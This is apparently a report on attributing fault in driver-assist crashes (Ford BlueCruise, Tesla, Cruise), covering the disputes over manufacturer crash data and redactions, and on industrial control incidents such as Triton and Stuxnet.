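The record therefore starts at about the last moment when immediate, full braking could have stopped the car in time. Drivers also need time to react. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, average reaction times were between 1.5 and 2 seconds, depending on how long drivers had looked away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had to notice the Elantra from about 109 metres away, well before the recording began. The record also starts too late to show when the Genesis changed lanes, so the NTSB could not tell how long the Elantra had been in view.

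Police read the airbag modules in both cases, but those modules did not record whether BlueCruise was on. Investigators needed Ford's technicians to read the other two modules, and Ford needed a special tool from its supplier to read the driver-monitoring data. The NTSB wrote that without that help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

### How the NTSB reached a finding about both driver and design

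The NTSB first ruled out several explanations. It found no mechanical defects from before the crash in either Ford, and the weather was clear and the roads dry. In San Antonio, police also found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

It then asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before the crash, another driver had changed lanes to avoid it. The Honda's lights were probably on. A laboratory found a stretched filament in a bulb that served as both brake and parking light, and a filament can stretch in a sudden impact if it is hot.

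The alert records are evidence that the driver was also distracted before the last five seconds. Each of the two alerts came only after he had looked away for five or eight seconds, depending on where he was looking. Together with the four seconds in the gaze record, this means he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He had also told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen, which was showing directions to a charging station.

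No recorder measures overreliance, so the NTSB inferred it from the driver's behaviour. He knew the system, had received two alerts, and still gave the road only brief glances. The inference is reasonable, but people also look at navigation screens when they are driving without assistance. The gaze record is much more direct evidence of his distraction than of why he thought it was safe to look away.

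Most of the evidence about design came from how the system worked. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so a driver could in principle look away 96% of the time without an alert. The criteria of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, call for a system to detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The module rated the San Antonio driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence.

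The Philadelphia module also rated its driver as attentive, with high confidence, because her eyes pointed towards the windshield. But a photograph from two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held in the same place. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. The test showed that the "attentive" rating was very weak evidence that she was watching the road. It did not prove that she was reading a phone, and investigators could not examine hers.

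She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. It based the estimate on a hospital test taken about three and a half hours later.

In its formal findings, the NTSB separated probable causes from contributing factors.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
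|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Driver's failure to respond because of distraction, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving | The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was drunk |
| Philadelphia | Driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, stemming from overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise | Driving about 27 mph over the limit; Ford's poor integration of speed management with BlueCruise |

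These findings are compatible because the driver's failure and the system's failure could each be a but-for cause of the crash. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the Honda, and so would a system that recognised it early enough. The recorder data do not establish which failure should be listed first. The NTSB's ordering reflects the division of work in a Level 2 system, where the driver is still responsible for watching for hazards.

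The case against the driver is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. In Philadelphia, the Elantra could have been visible for about five seconds at the Ford's speed, but the Genesis may have hidden it for part of that time. The NTSB reasoned that an attentive driver travelling at the 45 mph limit would probably have had time to react, so its conclusion depends on speed as well as attention. The NTSB also did not know how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise, and alcohol could explain much of the behaviour that the agency attributed partly to overreliance.

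Ford replied that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to CarPro, a car-buying site. This fits the evidence if it means only that no part broke or malfunctioned. The NTSB thought both crashes were probably beyond what the collision-avoidance systems of the time could handle. But a system can work as its maker intended and still contribute to a crash, as Uber's did in Tempe. Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents", though the drunk driver in the San Antonio crash was in the stopped Honda.

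### Katy: a pedal pressed to 100%

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, Texas, continued straight where the road ended at a junction, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told investigators that he last remembered being on Highway 6 in Full Self-Driving mode and that he then "passed out", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that uses learned models to steer and control speed.

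The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), gave the first federal account in July. The driver had engaged FSD, but data from the car indicated that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

According to court records reported by ABC7 Chicago, the driver did not press the brake or try to turn away, and investigators found no mechanical problem. He had used FSD on earlier deliveries that day without trouble. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family sued both him and Tesla.

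The pedal data are strong evidence against the claim that FSD chose the speed by itself. They do not show why the pedal was down. The driver may have pressed it deliberately, mistaken it for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it. Tests for a seizure, stroke or heart attack were negative, and he had no alcohol or street drugs in his system, but a brief faint can leave no trace. The searches suggest that he found FSD too cautious, which would fit a deliberate press, but they are weak evidence of what he was doing in those few seconds.

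The driver and the car can also each control part of the driving. The NTSB wrote both that FSD was engaged at the time of the crash and that the driver had overridden it. Both statements can be true if his foot controlled the speed while the system remained switched on. In that case, investigators still have to establish whether he or the car was steering. According to the court records, the car had been due to turn left, but it accelerated and the steering wheel turned right. Either the driver's hands or the car's motor could have turned the wheel.

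Some news coverage went further than the evidence. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) carried a summary that investigators blamed the driver and not the software. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) kept to the narrower finding that the driver had overridden the system. As of the July report, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and NHTSA had opened its own special crash investigation.

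### Spring: an empty driver's seat

On April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire, killing its owner and a passenger. Local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters, and early coverage raised the suspicion that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assist system, had been driving.

The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage and damaged its restraint control module, which can record speed, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. The NTSB (2021) sent the module to its recorder laboratory. The owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into the driver's seat, and the car then travelled only about 550 feet before it left the road. Investigators tested a similar Tesla on the same road and could switch on its cruise control but not Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

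By October 2021, investigators had examined the steering wheel and data from the event data recorder. The NTSB (2021) concluded that both front seats had been occupied and that an impact had damaged the wheel. CBS News reported that the recorder also showed a fastened driver's seat belt and accelerator movements "consistent with driver activity". The owner's body was in the left rear seat, and the NTSB concluded that he had probably moved there after the crash.

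The police were right that the driver's seat was empty, but that showed only where people were after the crash. IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Not at Fault in Fatal Crash, Safety Probe Finds* says the final report attributed the crash to the driver's speed and failure to control the car, because of alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. Data supplied by Tesla also showed no use of Autopilot while the owner had the car.

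The home video, the steering wheel and the test on the same road all support that finding, so it does not depend on Tesla alone. Any one of them by itself would leave some doubt. For example, a person filmed getting into the driver's seat could have moved before the crash, although 550 feet of driving left little time for that. The fastened belt and the accelerator movements make such a move very unlikely.

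### Why "off at impact" settles little

Control of a car can change in the last second before a crash, so a company or a driver may say truthfully that a driver-assist system was off when the car crashed, even if it was on a moment earlier. A driver who finally notices the danger may brake or turn the wheel, which can switch the system off. The system may also stop controlling the car when it reaches a situation it cannot handle, or the collision itself may shut it off.

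In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module recorded hands-free mode up to the collision and "off" immediately afterwards. The status in Tempe also changed around the moment of impact.

In June 2022, NHTSA reported a similar pattern in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. In 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot had given up control on average less than one second before the first impact. A record that Autopilot was off at impact can therefore be accurate but mislead readers about what was controlling the car just before the crash. The average does not explain why Autopilot disengaged in any particular car, and it is not evidence that Tesla designed it to avoid blame.

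At 72.4 mph, a driver who regains control one second before impact is 32 metres from the obstacle and needs about 60 metres to stop, even if they brake instantly. Braking cannot prevent the collision, though steering around the obstacle may still be possible. The driver's failure to brake in that second would therefore be little evidence of what caused the crash.

For this reason, NHTSA's reporting rule also covers crashes in which the system was off at impact. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash meets certain severity conditions, such as a death or an airbag deployment. At 72.4 mph, a car travels nearly a kilometre in 30 seconds.

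The 30-second window determines which crashes to report but doesn't establish their cause. A driver may switch a system off 25 seconds before a crash and then make an unrelated mistake. To distinguish this from a late handover, investigators need to know when and why control changed each time, and what the driver and the car did next. A record of only the two seconds before impact, like the Philadelphia module's, would miss most of that sequence.

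### Why the Fords did not brake

Control status and pedal data can show whether the driver or the car was in control, but they don't explain why a system failed to react. In the BlueCruise crashes, Ford's account of its design partly explained the failure. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and unnecessary sudden braking is dangerous on a highway. Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph, so the cruise control might not have slowed them even if the sensors had detected the obstacles perfectly.

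This fixed rule applied only to cruise control. Automatic emergency braking was supposed to work at any speed above 3 mph, although Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect its sensors to reach the confidence level needed to trigger braking in conditions like these. The drivers could have switched this function off, but the airbag modules recorded that it was enabled in both cars and had not requested braking.

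In the Philadelphia crash, emergency braking required a confidence of 5 out of 5 from the combined camera and radar signals, but the confidence never rose above 0. The camera's software detected no threat, so the NTSB thought the late detection, 0.4 seconds before impact, had probably come from radar alone.

But a camera image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet (30 metres) away, with what appears to be a person beside it. The camera was recording the road, so the problem was probably in how the software interpreted the image. Darkness, the Elantra's slight angle, the Genesis moving out of the way or a weakness in what the model had learned could each have contributed.

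Replaying the crash with a brighter scene, or without the Genesis, might distinguish between these possibilities, but the records are too sparse to reproduce what the software received. The module saved the road only as images of 120 by 160 pixels, one per second. The photograph of the San Antonio driver was 1,280 by 963 pixels, which is about 64 times as many pixels. The available data on other vehicles covered only the one directly ahead, although the system tracks several objects at once.

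The records also don't always show whether the car carried out a command. The Philadelphia system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module did not record whether the driver received one. It would have come too late to help her, but in another crash, whether the warning was delivered could determine whether the driver had a chance to react.

The car's recorders also did not store whether Ford's optional Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was on, or what speed limit it had detected. This function caps the car's set speed at 20 mph above the speed limit it detects. If it was on and had read the work zone's 45 mph signs, it should have allowed no more than 65 mph. The car's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The Ford's steady 71 to 72 mph was consistent with the function being off or using the old limit, so investigators could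 not tell which was true.

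## What happens when the manufacturer holds the evidence?

In the BlueCruise crashes, Ford's technicians read the cars' modules for federal investigators. Local police and bereaved families have less power to demand such help, and a manufacturer that expects a lawsuit has reason to be careful about what it hands over. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides fought over a file that Tesla received minutes after a fatal crash and later said it could not find.

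### The Key Largo snapshot

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

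After such a crash, a Tesla packs its data into one compressed file, which the company calls a snapshot. Tesla can turn the file into an "augmented video" of what the car was detecting, processing and commanding, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a hostile account that quotes the trial transcript, says the car sent the file within about three minutes. Tesla's server acknowledged receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, which was standard practice for Teslas according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Unlinking marks a file's storage space as free but leaves the contents there until new data overwrites them.

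Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked Tesla for the crash data the following month. Riso testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to put in his letter. He received call logs and an owner's manual, but no snapshot. In June he took the car's Autopilot and media computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Powering on the computer was risky because an automatic update could have overwritten the unlinked file.

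Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and diagnostic logs. It also searched for the snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found nothing under either and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the highway patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer to see what was there. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly who recovers data from wrecked Teslas, objected strongly and worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and the server's acknowledgement. Tesla then admitted it had possessed the data all along.

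### Concealment or a failed search?

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. She refused in April 2025. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to withhold or destroy anything, but she faulted the company for its "negligent failure" to locate the file and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs.

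Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". He said at trial that Tesla would never have hidden the file because it helped the defence. An index search can miss a file whose entry is wrong or absent. But an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. A deletion would explain why the search failed, but not who deleted the file or why. It is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that the data had been on its servers throughout.

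Bloom's ruling means the plaintiffs had not met the very high standard for proving bad faith. It does not establish that every step was innocent. In a separate Florida case about test records, a court found in October 2025 that Tesla "acted willfully" in disregarding two orders to produce documents, as CleanTechnica (2025) reported. That finding is relevant to Tesla's general conduct in litigation, but it is weak evidence about the snapshot.

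Whatever the reason, nobody outside Tesla could examine the most detailed record of the crash for five and a half years. The plaintiffs recovered it only because the police had kept the computers. Wrecked cars often go to salvage dealers, and Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), had handled cases in which the parts ended up all over North America. Greentheonly said Tesla has since tightened access to the data, and that he could not extract it if the same crash happened today.

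### What the file added

The case against McGee could be made from his own statements, without the snapshot. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He also agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed.

The snapshot was far more useful as evidence of what the system perceived. In the augmented video, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It planned a path straight through the Tahoe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car also detected a stop sign, the stop line and the end of the drivable road. It gave no audible alert and did not apply emergency braking. Autopilot gave up control, with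 a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car recorded no reason for giving up control.

The plaintiffs also said log data, which Tesla had produced late, showed that the car's radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. The following estimates use the same braking assumptions as for the Philadelphia crash and a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

| Distance at detection | Time to impact at 62 mph | If the car brakes fully at once | If the car alerts the driver at once |
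|---|---|---|---|
| 350 feet (radar, according to the plaintiffs) | 3.8 s | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 170 feet (vehicle) | 1.9 s | Stops with about 23 feet to spare | Hits at about 58 mph |
| 116 feet (pedestrian) | 1.3 s | Hits at about 30 mph | Hits at 62 mph |

If the video's detections were the earliest, an alert would have come too late for McGee, and only automatic braking could have prevented the crash. If the plaintiffs were right about the radar, a prompt alert might have been enough. But radar can register a stationary object without the software treating it as an obstacle, as Ford's design shows. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, never concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

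The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee was pressing the accelerator to go faster. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. Autopilot kept steering, so the driver and the system were each operating part of the car, as in the Katy crash. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled emergency braking.

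Some of the evidence concerned Tesla's design choices. Moore testified that map data on the Autopilot computer marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, yet the system stayed on. Tesla's records also contained 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing on Autopilot. The strikeouts are evidence of his habits, but also that Tesla had data on repeated misuse and still let him use the system.

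Both sides relied on the augmented video at trial. Smith argued that it proved McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that it proved the car had failed to warn him, which can be true even if McGee had time to react.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.5 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the damages against Tesla to $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

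Nobody knows how much the missing file influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the effect was probably significant, and Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that evidence about the data had prejudiced its case. Nelson and Philip Koopman, an expert witness against Toyota in *Bookout*, pointed instead to Autopilot's availability on unsuitable roads, weak driver monitoring and Tesla's marketing. Neither had worked on the case, and Koopman had not yet read the transcripts.

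Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending.

In July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false alarms. Those are serious objections to the finding of a defect. The brief's further claim that McGee had overridden "every safety feature" is too strong, because both sides agreed that Autopilot was still partly engaged, and the car was still steering.

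Other briefs focus on the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million.

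### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A company can also have the complete record, present it to regulators, and still leave them with a false impression. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

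The taxi's cameras recorded the dragging. Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

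Two outside firms reviewed the crash for Cruise and reported in January 2024. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had meant to play the full video in their meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it clearly. Staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it by then. The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The engineering firm Exponent found that the taxi's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was.

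Cruise was paying both firms, so their criticisms of the company are more persuasive than the finding on intent. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The omission affected attribution. Anyone who saw only the first part of the video would have blamed the human driver for starting the collision and credited the taxi with braking. The dragging was a further harm that would not have happened without the software's mistake.

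### How manufacturers learn of crashes

NHTSA depends on manufacturers to report driver-assist crashes, and they can report only the ones they know about. Ford learned of one BlueCruise crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the other about a month later from the NTSB. Tesla, by contrast, received the Key Largo snapshot within minutes.

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 of the driver-assist crashes that manufacturers reported to NHTSA, or about 85%. That is 5.7 times as many as all other manufacturers combined, but its crash rate need not be 5.7 times as high. The number of reports depends on three things:

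reported crashes = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes the manufacturer learns about

Suppose that Tesla drivers covered twice as many assisted miles as everyone else combined, and that Tesla learned of 85% of its crashes while other companies learned of 30% of theirs. Tesla would then file 2 × (0.85 ÷ 0.30), or about 5.7, times as many reports even if the crash rates were identical. These inputs are invented, and different ones could imply that Tesla's crash rate is higher or lower than its competitors'. Without reliable figures for mileage and missed crashes, researchers cannot use Tesla's 85% share of reports to rank the systems by safety.

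Tesla doesn't learn of every crash either. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that a crash can damage the car's antenna or happen where there is no mobile signal, and that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Only about 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag deployment.

A reported crash may also have little to do with the controller. NHTSA sorted 956 Tesla crashes for the same investigation and set aside 377 of them.

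| Reason for setting the crash aside | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| NHTSA could not determine what happened | 131 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the crash was unrelated to it | 81 |

### What the public cannot see

Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep parts of their crash reports confidential. Tesla withholds the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none.

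The public versions still give the city, month, time, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. Electrek compares these with local news and police accounts, and accepts a match only if no other crash that month fits. By October 15, 2026, it had matched nine fatal crashes whose public accounts had not mentioned a driver-assist system. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more from an ongoing investigation (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

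In one of the nine, a Model 3 crashed in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, killing its driver. Police suspected a medical episode. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reported that Tesla had told NHTSA a driver-assist system was "verified engaged" at 104 mph. This is good evidence that the public account was incomplete, but not that the system caused the crash. The driver could have been pressing the accelerator, as McGee was, or could have become ill while the system was on.

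Two other matches show what the redactions conceal. On October 6, 2025 a Tesla stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and on October 31 another stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* reports that other vehicles hit both cars and killed their drivers. Both Teslas were 2020 Model 3s. A software error could have stopped them, but so could a mechanical fault, the driver, or a safety function that halts the car when a driver stops responding. If both cars had the same software version, a shared error would be somewhat more likely. Tesla has withheld the versions, so outsiders cannot compare them.

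Tesla says it would suffer financial harm if it published the withheld information. This concern is partly reasonable, because competitors could use crash narratives and version numbers to work out how quickly Tesla's software was improving and where it still failed. Narratives can also identify victims, and early accounts may be wrong. Publication could penalise a company for having the telematics to detect its crashes. NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, so it can still investigate.

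But these arguments support removing specific details more than withholding almost every narrative. Tesla's competitors publish theirs, and dating a narrative or correcting it later can deal with an early mistake. Families, local police and independent researchers also investigate crashes, and they see only the public version.

### When manufacturer data gets the answer right

Manufacturers' data has also settled disputes quickly and correctly. About a month after the Katy crash, the NTSB reported from the pedal data that the driver "overrode" the system, as quoted in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Data from Toyota's recorders implicated some drivers and cleared others, and Uber's log showed its own system's errors in Tempe. If such data were destroyed or ignored because a company collected it, investigators would have to rely on people's memories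 and the wreckage.

These cases are good evidence that manufacturer data can be accurate, even when it harms the manufacturer, but weaker evidence that the public sees a fair sample of it. Suppose a company has files on 100 crashes, 80 that clear its system and 20 that implicate it. It releases 90% of the favourable files and 40% of the unfavourable ones.

| | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Files that clear the system | 72 | 8 |
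| Files that implicate the system | 8 | 12 |

Every released file could be accurate, yet 90% of them would clear the system, compared with 80% of all the files. Among the withheld files, 60% would implicate it. Electrek accuses Tesla of this kind of selection and says details of the Katy case came out because they favoured the company. It has not shown that the withheld reports are worse for Tesla, and it cannot without reading them. The NTSB itself published the pedal finding in Katy, but no federal investigator has published pedal data for Clute, so the public does not know whether that driver was also pressing the accelerator.

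## How have the causes of industrial control incidents been misidentified?

A carmaker may hold nearly all the data on a crash, but the evidence on an industrial incident is scattered among the plant's owner, the equipment suppliers and the staff who run the network. Sometimes nobody has collected the most important evidence.

In a plant, the controller is usually a small, rugged computer that follows fixed rules. A process-data archive, or historian, is a database of readings and settings over time. A safety shutdown system is a separate controller that stops the process when it becomes dangerous, whatever the main controller is doing.

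None of the six incidents below is known to have involved an AI controller. Intruders caused three of them, officials blamed intruders for two more on poor evidence, and the last involved conventional automation. They are relevant because people mistook a controller's behaviour for something else, or blamed an attack for what may have been a worn part or a mistake at the keyboard. They can't show how often causes are misidentified, because such errors become known only if somebody later corrects them.

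### Triton

In June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh's refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast for no apparent reason. Schneider Electric, the French company that makes the Triconex controller, tested the unit and found little wrong with it. The plant restarted after about a week.

An intruder tampering with the controller had apparently tripped it by accident. Nobody realised this, so the intruder kept access to the plant's network for another two months.

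On the evening of 4 August, the safety system shut down part of the complex again. E&E News, which reconstructed the case from interviews and unpublished documents, reported that control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the controllers had stopped the process because their redundant processors compared program code and found a mismatch. Either a hardware fault or deliberate tampering can produce a mismatch, so the check alone does not identify the cause.

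This time the investigation went beyond the safety controllers. Engineers found unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned part of the company, then found the malicious code later called Triton, which had infected six safety controllers. The second shutdown lasted ten days and, by Idaho National Laboratory's estimate, cost about $938,000 in revenue, but it caused no physical damage. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said the worst case would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

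Accounts of the June investigation conflict. Gutmanis described it at a conference in 2019, and Schneider replied in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

| Account | Where Schneider tested the unit | Finding in June |
|---|---|---|
| Gutmanis | At the plant, then in its laboratory | Schneider blamed a mechanical failure |
| Schneider | Only in its laboratory in California | No fault in the components |
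| E&E News | At the plant, then in a laboratory | Nothing very unusual |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Not specified | A mechanical fault, credited to refinery engineers in one passage and to Schneider's in another |

Idaho National Laboratory worked from public reports, so its account is not independent evidence that anyone blamed a mechanical fault. Gutmanis was close to the August response but was describing an earlier inquiry by another company. Schneider knew what its laboratory had found, but it also had a reputation to protect. The date of the shutdown is also uncertain, because Idaho National Laboratory gives 2 June, a Friday, while Gutmanis and E&E News both say it happened on a Saturday.

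The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a finding of "no fault" should also have raised suspicion. If the unit was healthy and the plant was running normally, the shutdown still had no explanation. Some invented numbers show how a clean test changes the odds. Suppose that 90% of such unexplained shutdowns come from hardware, 9% from innocent errors in software or settings, and 1% from intruders, and that a unit with a hardware fault passes a laboratory test 20% of the time because some faults come and go.

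| Cause | Before the test | Chance of passing the test | After the unit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | 90% | 20% | 64% |
| Innocent software or settings error | 9% | 100% | 32% |
| Intruder | 1% | 100% | 4% |

An intermittent hardware fault would still be the most likely cause, so it was reasonable to suspect one. But a 4% chance that an intruder controls a refinery's safety system is far too high to leave uninvestigated.

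The June inquiry concentrated on the controller and not the rest of the plant. Schneider said its laboratory could test only whether the controllers performed their safety function correctly. Nobody traced which computers had been communicating with the controller, or who had logged in to the workstation that programmed it. Gutmanis said that investigators should have asked what had happened in the plant, and that they had missed several warning signs. Idaho National Laboratory later counted 41 observable signs that preceded the August shutdown, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. The laboratory compiled that count with hindsight, already knowing what to look for.

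The inquiry may also have destroyed its best evidence. Triton ran in the controller's working memory, so a restart would erase it. Schneider said that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to California, and that "the memory was cleared" once they lost power. Even a perfect laboratory examination would then have found a normal controller. An ordinary repair step had erased the evidence that could distinguish between the explanations, as also happens when a restart makes a new valve seem to have worked.

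In computer security, "attribution" often means naming the attacker. An Iranian group looked like a plausible suspect at first, but in 2018 the security company FireEye linked the intrusion with "high confidence" to a research institute in Moscow. Engineers could establish that tampering had caused the shutdowns without knowing who was responsible.

### Natanz and Maroochy Shire

Operators at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant had a harder problem, because their instruments showed false readings. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of them around the end of 2009. A malicious program called Stuxnet, which E&E News and other outlets attribute to the United States, had been changing the centrifuges' speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

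The operators saw machines fail under apparently normal conditions. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the Iranians had blamed bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. They shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges to look for problems when only a few had failed, and dismissed some staff. They eventually posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw, because they no longer trusted the instruments. Sanger's sources were mostly unnamed officials with some reason to present the operation as a success, so his account of what the Iranians believed is less certain than the replacement of centrifuges, which international inspectors observed.

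The new explanation came from the kind of computers used in offices rather than from the broken centrifuges. In June 2010, a Belarusian antivirus company found the program while examining an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting. Analysts at Symantec and the German consultant Ralph Langner then worked out that it acted only on a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motor drives, which matched the equipment at Natanz. In November, Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

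This is strong evidence that Stuxnet was built to damage centrifuges like those at Natanz, but it doesn't show how many the worm destroyed. The centrifuge model Iran used was fragile and often broke without interference. Some of the 1,000 machines probably failed for the reasons the operators first suspected.

In Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, an engineer identified the cause while the incidents were still happening. The council's sewage system had 142 pumping stations that exchanged radio messages with a central computer. From late January 2000, pumps failed to run, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage eventually spilled into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel.

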